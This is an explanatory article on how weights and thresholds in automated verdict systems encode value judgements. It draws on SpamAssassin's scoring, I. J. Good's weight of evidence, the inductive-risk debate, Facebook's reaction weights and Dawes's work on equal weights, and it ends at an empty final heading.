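# Fixed Scoring Weights or Retraining: How to Encode Judgements in Automated Verdict Systems

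## What are scoring weights, and in what ways can they be changed?

An automated verdict system is software that turns evidence about a case into a score, rank or class that someone then acts on. Examples include spam filters, programs that rank job applicants and tools that grade written answers. Most of these systems consider several factors at once, and a scoring weight is a number that sets how much one factor counts. People can set the weights as constants and change them by hand, or have a model learn them from examples and change them by retraining it.

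### From evidence to verdict

A verdict system begins with evidence, such as a message, a file, or a claim and the documents cited for it. It gives the case a number on each consideration separately, the criterion score. It then multiplies each criterion score by the weight for that criterion, adds the products into a total, and compares the total with a threshold, the point at which the verdict changes. For criterion scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ:

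total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The verdict is positive if the total reaches the threshold. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (Asudeh and Jagadish, 2019) defines a scoring function as the same weighted sum and notes that many functions used in practice are linear. Designers can often convert others to this form. For example, if a system multiplies its criteria, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

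An invented claim checker, for example, decides whether a factual claim counts as "supported". It scores the reliability of the source (R), the directness of the evidence (D) and independent corroboration (C), each from 0 to 10. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 6.0.

| Case | R | D | C | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 6.1 | supported |
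| 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 2.0 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.2 | supported |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 5.9 | not supported |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 2.5 + 2.7 + 1.2 = 6.4 | supported |

Case 3 fails by a tenth of a point although it has the most reliable source of the four, while case 2 passes with the least reliable source. With these weights, one point of reliability counts as much as two and a half points of corroboration. The arithmetic doesn't establish that this ratio is right, so the choice of weights expresses values.

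Only the proportions between the weights matter. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 with a threshold of 60 would give every claim the same verdict as before. Asudeh and Jagadish picture a set of weights as a ray from the origin, and every point along the ray puts the cases in the same order. So a single weight means little by itself. To work out how a reliability weight of 0.5 can affect a verdict, a reader also needs the other weights, the scale of the criterion scores and the threshold.

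SpamAssassin, an open-source e-mail filter, uses the same arithmetic. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program tests each message against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and marks the message as spam if the total is high enough. The criterion score is therefore 1 if a rule applies and 0 if it does not, and what its developers call a rule's "score" is a weight in the sense above. The default threshold is 5.0, which the developers describe in the configuration manual as "quite aggressive". They recommend 8.0 or 10.0 for internet providers, who filter mail for many people with different habits.

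### Where weights come from

People can choose the weights themselves, as the designer of the claim checker did. Asudeh and Jagadish write that the US News university ranking and the FIFA football rankings use weights that experts assigned, and that people who specify scoring functions rarely aim for precision and settle for something that seems reasonable. In their example, the owner of an estate agency wants to promote her three best agents. She gives sales and customer satisfaction a weight of 1 each because she thinks they are about equally important and 1 is the obvious number.

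Developers can instead derive the weights from data. They collect cases with known answers, use a program to search for the weights that reproduce those answers with the fewest errors, and then fix those weights as constants. The SpamAssassin developers did this with a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, in versions up to 3.0.0. Since then they have used a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its errors. According to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the data consists of roughly a million real messages, which about fifteen volunteers sorted by hand. People still choose the acceptable rate of false alarms, which can't be derived from the messages. A comment in SpamAssassin's file of scores gives the target as about one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold.

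*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes two kinds of "known answers". The first is past human decisions, such as the grades that teachers gave to earlier essays. The aim is then to make similar decisions, not necessarily to recover the weights that the teachers implicitly used. The second is outcomes, such as the college grades of students admitted in earlier years. Whatever best predicts the outcome then determines the weights, so the debate shifts from how much each criterion should count to which outcome to predict.

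The SpamAssassin developers point out that when scores are summed, the proper score for each rule depends on all the other rules. One component of their filter estimates the probability that a message is spam, and separate rules apply to separate bands of that probability. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* reports that fitting can give the band around 80 per cent a higher score than the band around 99 per cent. A message in the top band usually triggers many other rules and will reach the threshold anyway, so the fitting program can lower that band's score to avoid some false alarms. A fitted weight therefore measures what a criterion adds to all the others and shouldn't be read as a measure of the criterion's importance.

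A third kind of system has no explicit scoring weights. An example is a large language model that reads the claim and the documents and answers "supported" or "not supported" directly. None of the model's billions of parameters is the weight of source reliability. Reliability may well influence its answers, and someone could estimate how strongly by varying the sources and comparing the verdicts.

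Many systems mix these origins. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the formula that Twitter published in 2023 for ranking posts. Trained models estimate the probability of each action a user might take on a post, such as liking, retweeting or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a stated weight and adds the products. The criterion scores therefore come from trained models, while the weights are constants. Taken at face value, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

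The platform, now called X, has since moved towards the trained model. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter article on the code that xAI released in May 2026, quotes the company's statement that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The article describes what remains as one transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with little around it. The company's statement concerns the model's inputs, so it does not alone establish whether the outputs are still multiplied by constants.

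### "Fixed" does not mean "chosen by hand"

A fixed weight stays the same until a person changes it, whether it was set by hand or fitted to data. SpamAssassin uses both kinds. When its developers refitted the scores for version 3.2.0, the fitting program could change 590 of them, but the maintainers had locked another 70. They locked some because the rules fire often on both spam and legitimate mail and should not have a significant score. They locked others because the rules detect tricks that no spammer has yet tried. The maintainers wanted these rules to count heavily the first time a spammer tried one of the tricks, and there were no cases from which to fit a weight.

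The probability bands are in the locked group too. The developers fixed their values because the fitted ones, though statistically defensible, confused users. In the April 2024 version of the SpamAssassin file, the scores rise from band to band up to 99 per cent, as a reader would expect.

A person can also adjust a weight by hand without fixing it. The same file has three scores (0.9, 1.7 and 2.5) for senders on a blocklist called Mailspike. They are in a section that the fitting program can change, under a note to adjust them by hand after each fit so that they rise linearly. The next fit may undo those adjustments.

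Even when a program chooses the weights, people set limits on its choices, so a fitted weight seldom depends on the data alone. The SpamAssassin developers do not let a rule that detects spam receive a negative score, since spammers would trigger it on purpose to lower their messages' scores. They also do not want any fitted score above 5.0, because a single rule would then be enough to mark a message as spam.

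### Edit, refit, retrain

Editing a weight means changing the constant by a deliberate, recorded decision. If the owner of the claim checker decides that corroboration deserves a weight above 0.2, she enters a new number. Before anyone relies on the new verdicts, she can use the stored criterion scores to compute which ones will change. SpamAssassin's guide to adjusting scores recommends edits where a site's mail differs from the average. For example, it advises medical organisations to lower the scores of drug-related rules and mortgage brokers to lower the scores of rules about debt.

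The guide also works through a spam message that got past a cautious site's filter with a total of 1.3 against a threshold of 9.0. The highest-scoring rule it triggered looks for three exclamation marks in the subject line. If a search of the site's own mail finds this rule on 300 spam messages and 3 legitimate ones, the guide recommends raising the score and suggests doubling it, from 0.65 to 1.3 in this configuration. The guide notes that the message would still pass, with a total of about 1.9, but the administrator knows exactly what the edit did and why it was not enough.

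Refitting means estimating the weights again from labelled cases while keeping the criterion scores fixed. For the claim checker, someone would collect a few hundred claims that human fact-checkers had already judged, then use a program to find the three weights that, applied to the existing R, D and C scores, best reproduce those judgements. All three weights may change at once, without anyone having stated a reason for any of the changes.

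A refit also needs a steady supply of cases. Hardin's *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* describes how SpamAssassin's refit ran in April 2026. Every night, a scheduled job estimates scores from mail that volunteers have sorted and commits them to version control. The job requires at least 100,000 legitimate messages. On one run it found 66,682 and stopped. Because publication depended on the refit, no rule updates went out either, including fixes for unrelated bugs. Hardin proposed keeping the old scores whenever new ones could not be estimated. Although the job's scores are stored as constants in a file, they are not fixed weights, because they can change overnight without anyone deciding to change them.

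Retraining means training the model again, which may change the criterion scores, the way they combine, or both. SpamAssassin, for example, has a Bayesian classifier that counts how often each word has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail and uses the counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. The manual for its training program, *sa-learn*, advises users to supply at least 1,000 messages of each kind and reports no significant gain beyond about 5,000. Retraining may move a message from the probability band around 50 per cent, which carries a score of 0.8 in the usual configuration, to the band around 99 per cent, which carries 3.5. The message then receives a different score, although the scores assigned to the two bands are locked and stay the same.

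The same thing could happen to the claim checker if a trained model supplied R. Retraining might lower the source's score in case 1 from 8 to 7, and the total would drop by half a point even though the weight was still 0.5. If one model produces the verdict directly, we can't even tell whether a change came from the criterion scores or the weights, because there is no boundary between the scores and their combination.

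Retraining can also happen without anyone deciding to do it. By default, SpamAssassin trains its classifier automatically on incoming mail, using its other rules to choose which messages serve as examples of spam. The manual recommends some supervised training as a supplement. According to the manual, the classifier's mistakes are also harder to explain than those of other rules. People can easily see why a rule that looks for the name of a drug made a mistake, but the only explanation for a classifier's mistake is that the message resembled past spam.

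### What a documented constant records

Anyone with access to the file can read a constant such as 0.2, but not why it was chosen. A useful record includes the value, the reason for it, who set it and when, any test results, and the earlier values with their reasons. For the claim checker, it might include that a named editor lowered the corroboration weight from 0.3 to 0.2 on a given date because news outlets often copy the same agency report, and how many verdicts the change altered on a set of 200 test claims.

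The comments in SpamAssassin's score file show how uneven such records can be after years of maintenance. For a rule about encoded characters in web addresses, the four old scores (one for each configuration of the filter) remain visible above the new value of 0.1, with a bug number and the remark "performing terribly 6/2019". The remark gives a date but only a vague reason, and the entry has no name or performance figures. Another comment gives a test statistic, the exact day of the change, and the reason the rule stays in the file, which is that other rules depend on it. In a third, dated May 2021 and marked with a user name, a maintainer wrote that there was little or no test mail for the rule and that users were complaining of false alarms.

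The most informative comment concerns a check on whether the sending server has permission to use the sender's domain. Passing the check earns almost no credit. The developers kept the credit small because spammers would quickly arrange to pass if it earned them more, a reason nobody could infer from the number or the data.

Hundreds of other lines contain only a name and a number. For fitted scores this is less of a gap than it seems, because the same procedure explains every number and can be documented separately. SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* asks whoever runs a refit to compare the error rates on the fitting data with those on held-out messages, store the settings with the new scores, and post the test results in the project's bug tracker.

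*When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that where a policy is vague, the programmers who turn it into code may fill the gaps with their own judgements and so make policy without authorisation. If the name of the person who set a constant is recorded beside it, a reader can check whether that person had the authority to set it. When a model reaches the verdict directly, developers can record the training data, the training run and the test results, but there is no line in any file where they could explain why reliability counts for half.

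## Why is choosing a weight a value judgement?

### Weights as exchange rates

A reason for giving reliability half the weight has to justify how much reliability counts relative to the other criteria. In the claim checker, one point of source reliability (R) offsets 2.5 points of independent corroboration (C). If the source in case 1 scored 7 instead of 8, the claim's score would drop from 6.1 to 5.6 and the claim would fail. C would have to rise from 3 to 5.5 to restore the original score. In general, one point of criterion i offsets wᵢ/wⱼ points of criterion j.

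Someone who thinks a point of reliability is worth only one point of corroboration might choose weights of 0.35 for R, 0.3 for D (directness) and 0.35 for C. With the threshold still at 6.0, case 1 would score 5.35 and fail. So two people can agree on every criterion score and still disagree about the verdict. Similarly, language models used as judges tend to agree on which attributes matter but rank them differently.

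When people describe weights as degrees of importance, as in "reliability matters more than corroboration", the statement has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. If the designer starts scoring corroboration from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, she must cut its weight from 0.2 to 0.02 to keep every verdict the same. The weight falls because each point now stands for less corroboration, even though corroboration is as important as before.

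The meaning of a weight also depends on what the end points of each scale represent. If a C score of 10 stands for two independent confirmations, 2.5 points are worth half a confirmation, but if it stands for twenty, they are worth five. So the same weights of 0.5 and 0.2 can reflect very different opinions about a good source. In careful methods for eliciting weights, people therefore compare specific steps on each scale rather than importance in general.

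### Weights that measure evidence

Some exchange rates are matters of fact. All three of the claim checker's criteria are evidence on a single question, whether the claim is true, and there can be a correct answer to how strongly a piece of evidence bears on that question. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on the German Enigma cipher, spent much of his career on how to measure this. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of evidence E in favour of a hypothesis H as the logarithm of a ratio:

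W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ]

The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call it the Bayes factor or, in simple cases, the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the posterior odds, where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence equal the posterior log-odds.

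Suppose a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A report from a certain kind of source is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a second, independent document is three times as likely. The odds become 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92. In base-10 logarithms, the two weights are 0.602 and 0.477, and they add up to 1.079, the logarithm of 12. Turing called the unit on this scale the ban. A tenth of it is a deciban, which Good considered about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The two documents weigh about 6.0 and 4.8 decibans.

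A system that adds up such numbers is a scoring system like the claim checker, but its designer would have to defend her weights differently. She would need to count how often each kind of evidence accompanies claims already known to be true or false.

Simple addition also requires the two documents to be independent, both among true claims and among false ones. If the second document copies the first, it contributes a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, and the probability stays at 0.8. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) restates the general rule, which is to weigh each new item on the assumption that the earlier ones are already known. This prevents the same evidence from being counted twice. SpamAssassin's fitted scores depend on one another for much the same reason.

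A disagreement about an evidential weight can be entirely about facts and reasoning, so resolving it may not require anyone to change their values. For example, the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not admit evidence that a man accused of killing his wife had battered her, because few batterers murder their wives. Good replied that this overlooked the fact that somebody had murdered her. Using statistics Dershowitz had quoted, Good calculated that if a man battered his wife about once a year and she was murdered, the odds of his guilt were about 10 to 1 before considering any other evidence.

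In many systems, though, the criteria are not evidence of any one fact. The estate agency owner who adds sales to customer satisfaction is deciding what she wants from her agents, not estimating the probability that someone is a good agent. She can't learn the right ratio from past cases unless she first names an outcome to predict, such as next year's profit. The claim checker's 2.5 could be an estimate of how well a reliable source predicts a true claim, or an editor's policy of favouring established outlets. The file would contain the same two constants in both cases, but data could refute only the estimate.

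### The threshold and the costs of errors

Even perfectly estimated weights produce some wrong verdicts. Turing found that if the weight of evidence follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Evidence that favours the truth by an average of 10.8 decibans, the total in the example above, would then have a standard deviation of nearly 10 and would point towards the wrong answer in about 13 per cent of cases.

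Somebody therefore has to decide which errors to risk. I. J. Good wanted weights of evidence to depend only on probabilities, not on utilities, which measure how good or bad the outcomes are. Utilities matter when someone has to act, and a verdict system accounts for them in its threshold.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C_FP the cost of a false positive (accepting a false claim) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (rejecting a true one). Assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

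p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If accepting a falsehood is four times as bad as rejecting a truth, the penalties are 4 and 1, and the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The claim with a probability of 0.92 passes. A publisher who thinks accepting a falsehood is 19 times as bad needs a probability of at least 0.95, and so must reject the same claim on the same evidence. A reporter collecting leads may think missing a true story is four times as bad as accepting a false one, which lowers her threshold to 0.2. As with weights, only the ratio matters, so penalties of 40 and 10 also give 0.8.

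The rule is a special case of what Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, which is to choose the act with the greatest expected value. The rule also helps explain why SpamAssassin's developers recommend a higher threshold to internet providers, who have more ways to lose a wanted message.

### The argument from inductive risk

Jeffrey was taking part in a dispute over whether scientists, too, must make such choices. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this risk brings ethics into the method of science itself. He set aside some familiar arguments for a similar conclusion, such as that scientists choose which problems to study or that they have human biases, because opponents could reply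 that the choice of problem comes before the science and that a good scientist keeps her biases out of it.

Rudner starts from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He argues that statisticians make the same decision whenever they pick a significance level, since a level of 5 per cent means accepting a certain risk of error.

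Rudner argued that scientists must judge whether evidence is strong enough even if they only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is enough. His reason was that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and has therefore judged the evidence for it strong enough.

Jeffrey granted that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" leaves out what the vaccine is for. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist accepts or rejects the statement once for everybody, her standard of evidence will be wrong for one of them,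 and even the strictest standard will be wrong for everyone who needs less evidence. If she gives them the probability instead, each can decide based on how bad the possible mistakes would be in their own case.

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that it is no more the scientist's business to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He acknowledged that his own position needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, would be hard to put into practice, and doesn't resemble science as we know it, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. He wrote that these difficulties "may be fatal", but that the opposing view still fails even if they are.

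Later philosophers have defended Rudner's conclusion in other ways. Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and extended it to decisions that researchers make earlier, such as how to classify borderline evidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but strengthens it with a more general assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results. She concludes that science advisers must make value judgements for pragmatic reasons. For example, an adviser who may report only "likely" or "unlikely" has to decide where the boundary lies, even if nobody asks her to accept a hypothesis.

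Rudner and Jeffrey agree that whoever accepts or rejects hypotheses makes value judgements, but they disagree about whether accepting or rejecting them is a scientist's job. Much of this dispute does not apply to verdict systems, because they are built to accept or reject. A spam filter has to put each message in either the inbox or the spam folder. A claim checker could follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing a probability, such as 0.92, and letting readers set their own thresholds, but if it prints "supported", someone has already set a threshold for them.

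Rudner's answer to the objection also applies, to some extent, to software. The figure of 0.92 depends on someone having decided that ratios of 4 and 3 were well enough established to use. If the second ratio is really 2, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is about 0.89. A user with a threshold of 0.8 would still get the same verdict, but a user with a threshold of 0.9 would get the opposite one. How carefully the designer should check the ratio therefore depends on what people will do with the result. Values affect when to stop checking, although Jeffrey and Good seem to be right that the ratio itself is not a matter of values.

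### Does fitting the weights remove the choice?

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designers still make value judgements when they let a program find the weights. Drawing on work on inductive risk, he examines machine learning in general and, in particular, systems that predict whether a convicted or accused person will offend again. He argues that such systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them requires trade-offs that can affect some groups more than others.

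These trade-offs are easiest to see in the threshold. If a court detains everyone whom a system classes as high risk, and detaining a person who would not have reoffended is four times as bad as releasing one who would have, the error-cost rule sets the threshold at 0.8. If releasing the person who would have reoffended is four times as bad instead, the threshold is 0.2. A defendant with a 0.5 predicted probability of reoffending is released under the first policy and detained under the second, and the court could not settle which policy to adopt by collecting better data.

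Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, which also discusses recidivism prediction, that values enter not only at this last step and in the data at the beginning, but also through choices in the design of the learning program. The choices of label, sample and loss function are examples.

The label is the answer that the program learns to reproduce. A designer who chooses later outcomes over past human decisions still has to choose which outcome to use. No court has a record of every offence committed after release, so designers have to use something officials do record, such as a new arrest or conviction. A model fitted to arrests will give weight to anything that predicts arrest, which may include how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Whether arrest is an acceptable substitute for reoffending depends partly on facts about policing and partly on which mistakes a court is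 prepared to make.

The mix of claims in the sample affects how much each kind of error counts. Suppose the claim checker's designer fits her weights to 900 political claims and 100 medical ones, and the program minimises the number of mistakes. It will choose a set of weights that corrects ten political verdicts even if it spoils nine medical ones. She may think medical mistakes do more harm and should count for more. Collecting ten times as many claims in the same proportions won't help her, because the program will still make the same trade-off.

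The loss function is the formula that the program tries to minimise, and it sets a price on each kind of error. Suppose that two sets of weights give these results on the same 200 claims:

| Weights | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Errors | Cost at 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 14 | 38 |
| B | 3 | 15 | 18 | 27 |

A program that counts errors will choose A, while one that gives each accepted falsehood a weight of 4 and each rejected truth a weight of 1 will choose B. Counting errors is also a value judgement, because it treats both kinds as equally bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. SpamAssassin's developers made a different judgement when they set their strict target for false alarms.

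A designer can avoid part of the value judgement by using a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities instead of correct verdicts. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted probabilities will not depend on how bad each kind of error is. The designer can then consider this only when setting the threshold, much as Jeffrey wanted the scientist to leave it to the doctor and the vet. But a model with three weights will usually be too simple to be accurate for every kind of case, so the loss function will influence which cases get the worse estimates. The designer also still has to choose the label and the sample.

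Fitting can answer a factual question, such as which weights best predict a given label in a given set of cases. It can save a designer from guessing and may show that her guess was badly wrong, but it doesn't establish whether she asked the right question.

### The weights on Facebook's reactions

Facebook's staff argued for years about one such set of weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstruct the argument in a Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds counted each of these reactions as five likes.

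Facebook gave reactions a high weight partly because people were posting and talking to each other less. A reaction also took slightly more effort than a like, which suggested that the post had made a stronger impression. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company also tended to put high weights on new features that it wanted people to use. It had told the news site Mashable only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

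The objections came early. Nieman Lab (2021), a publication on journalism, reproduces a message in which an employee asks whether the weight will lead to "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A staff member also warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. Combining the dates in the Post article with a detail from Techdirt gives the following values, in likes per reaction:

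| From | Love | Sad | Haha | Wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Some coverage singled out the angry emoji. Fortune (2021), for instance, attributed the spread of anger on Facebook to this emoji being worth five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five reactions had the same weight, and criticises the Post for a headline and a graphic that suggested otherwise, although the Post's article does mention the equal weights. The correction matters because Facebook had decided not to distinguish between anger and love, rather than to reward anger more.

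Techdirt and the Post disagree about what Facebook changed in 2018. Techdirt reports that it cut only the angry reaction's weight to four, whereas Merrill and Oremus report in the Post that it cut the weights of all five reactions to four. The Post's version fits the later documents better. In 2019 an employee wrote that a new proposal depended on executives being comfortable with "different values for different reaction types", which would be odd if the company had already given one reaction a different value the year before.

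A 2020 document lists weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry reactions. With each reaction weighted as five likes, the love reactions would have been worth 55 billion likes and the angry reactions about 2.1 billion, so most of the extra credit went to posts that people loved. The effect on individual posts could still have been large, because angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of content and the system scored each post separately for each user.

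Another constant in the same system failed because of the scale of the scores. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, the company could halve its score. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving usually pushed a harmful one well down the feed. But the scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion, which was enough to put them at the top of the feed even after halving.

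The staff who argued about the angry reaction disagreed partly about values. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. The data scientists could show how often angry reactions appeared on misinformation, but not how much reach a protest movement should lose to reduce that misinformation. In 2019 the company dropped a plan to value the reactions differently, which an employee later described as a victory for "the voice of caution". Keeping the weights equal was also a decision about how much anger should count, and it left an angry reaction worth four likes.

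After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same. Facebook changed several other weights in the same round, so this cut may not account for all of the improvement. The finding weakened the commercial case for the old weight, since the company had counted reactions so heavily to keep people engaged, but it did not address the employee's concern about protest movements.

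## How much does the exact size of a weight matter?

Whether an angry reaction should count for four likes or five is partly a question of values, but arithmetic and experiments can show how many verdicts depend on the choice. Psychologists began studying a version of this question in the 1950s, when they compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. They found that a formula with crude weights often predicts almost as well as one with the best possible weights. This holds across large groups of cases, but a single case near the threshold can still pass with one set of weights and fail with another.

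### Experts, formulas and crude weights

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared predictions, such as whether a student will do well, made by experts who read the file with those made by a formula that combines the recorded facts. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects them. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. The notes also quote a later count of 136 studies, in which the experts were more accurate no more than 5 per cent of the time.

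Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, asked how much of this success came from the weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he argued that even formulas with random weights beat human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), he set out the evidence from five comparisons. He calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are the best for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if someone chose them in a cruder way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship.

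| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
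| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to predict the diagnoses of 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality test. The judges who predicted grades had ten measures for each of 90 graduate students, including test scores and ratings by other students. The formula for predicting faculty ratings used 111 students' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their college. In the last study, people estimated the values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on size, shape and greyness. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights per study. They fixed the sign of each weight, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour, and chose its size at random.

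Equal weights beat the average judge in all five comparisons. They also beat fitted weights on new cases in every comparison that included fitted weights, except the first. The evidence is limited, though, because the second and third rows concern the same students, and the figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee is based on only 23 of the 111.

Researchers had also fitted a formula to each judge's predictions, and on average these formulas predicted better than the judges did. Random weights did about as well as the weights derived from the judges, which weakens the explanation that a formula does better because it keeps a judge's expertise and removes the inconsistency. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated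 the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that used the doctors' codes did.

### Why crude weights do well

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) points out that fitted weights partly reflect noise in the cases used to fit them, and that a few extreme cases can change the weights a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the data. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per criterion to do better than equal weights. The study of grades had only nine per criterion, while the study of psychiatric patients had 78, which may be why fitted weights did better there.

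Einhorn and Hogarth had recommended equal weights in 1975 for similar reasons, but not when a large sample shows that the true weights are unequal. Wainer went further and argued that equal weights lose little even if the designer knows the best ones. When the criteria and the outcome are standardised (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), using a weight of a where β would be best lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by (β − a)². Using 0.8 where 0.9 would be best therefore loses 0.1², or 1 per cent of the variance.

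When criteria are uncorrelated, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each one. If each best weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the designer uses 0.5 throughout, the expected loss per criterion is 0.5²/12, or about 2 per cent of the variance in the outcome. This is twice the figure in Wainer's paper, which leaves out the density of the distribution when it averages the losses. The result applies only to short lists of criteria, because three uncorrelated criteria with weights in this range would already explain about 80 per cent of the variance on average.

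The similarity of two sets of weights can also be computed without any outcome. Let w and v be the two sets, and let R be the table of correlations between the standardised criteria. The correlation between the two totals is:

w′Rv / √(w′Rw × v′Rv)

Take weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for two criteria with a correlation of 0.5:

- w′Rv = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75
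- w′Rw = 0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79
- v′Rv = 0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The result is 0.75 / √(0.79 × 0.75), or 0.97. One designer gives the first criterion more than twice the weight of the second, the other treats them alike, and their totals are nearly interchangeable. This is because a case that scores well on one criterion tends to score well on the other, so it matters less which of them counts for more. The same two sets of weights give these results for other correlations between the criteria:

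| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 |

In the last row, cases that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on the other, so more of the comparisons depend on the weights. This often happens when the options have already been through some selection. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver. The police wanted a bullet that would more reliably stop a person from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them or to threaten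 bystanders, and the city council accepted it.

In a footnote, Dawes observes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Within that group, a bullet with more stopping power must also do more harm, so the choice depends entirely on the weights. The equal weights were a compromise between people with different values.

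### Cases near the threshold

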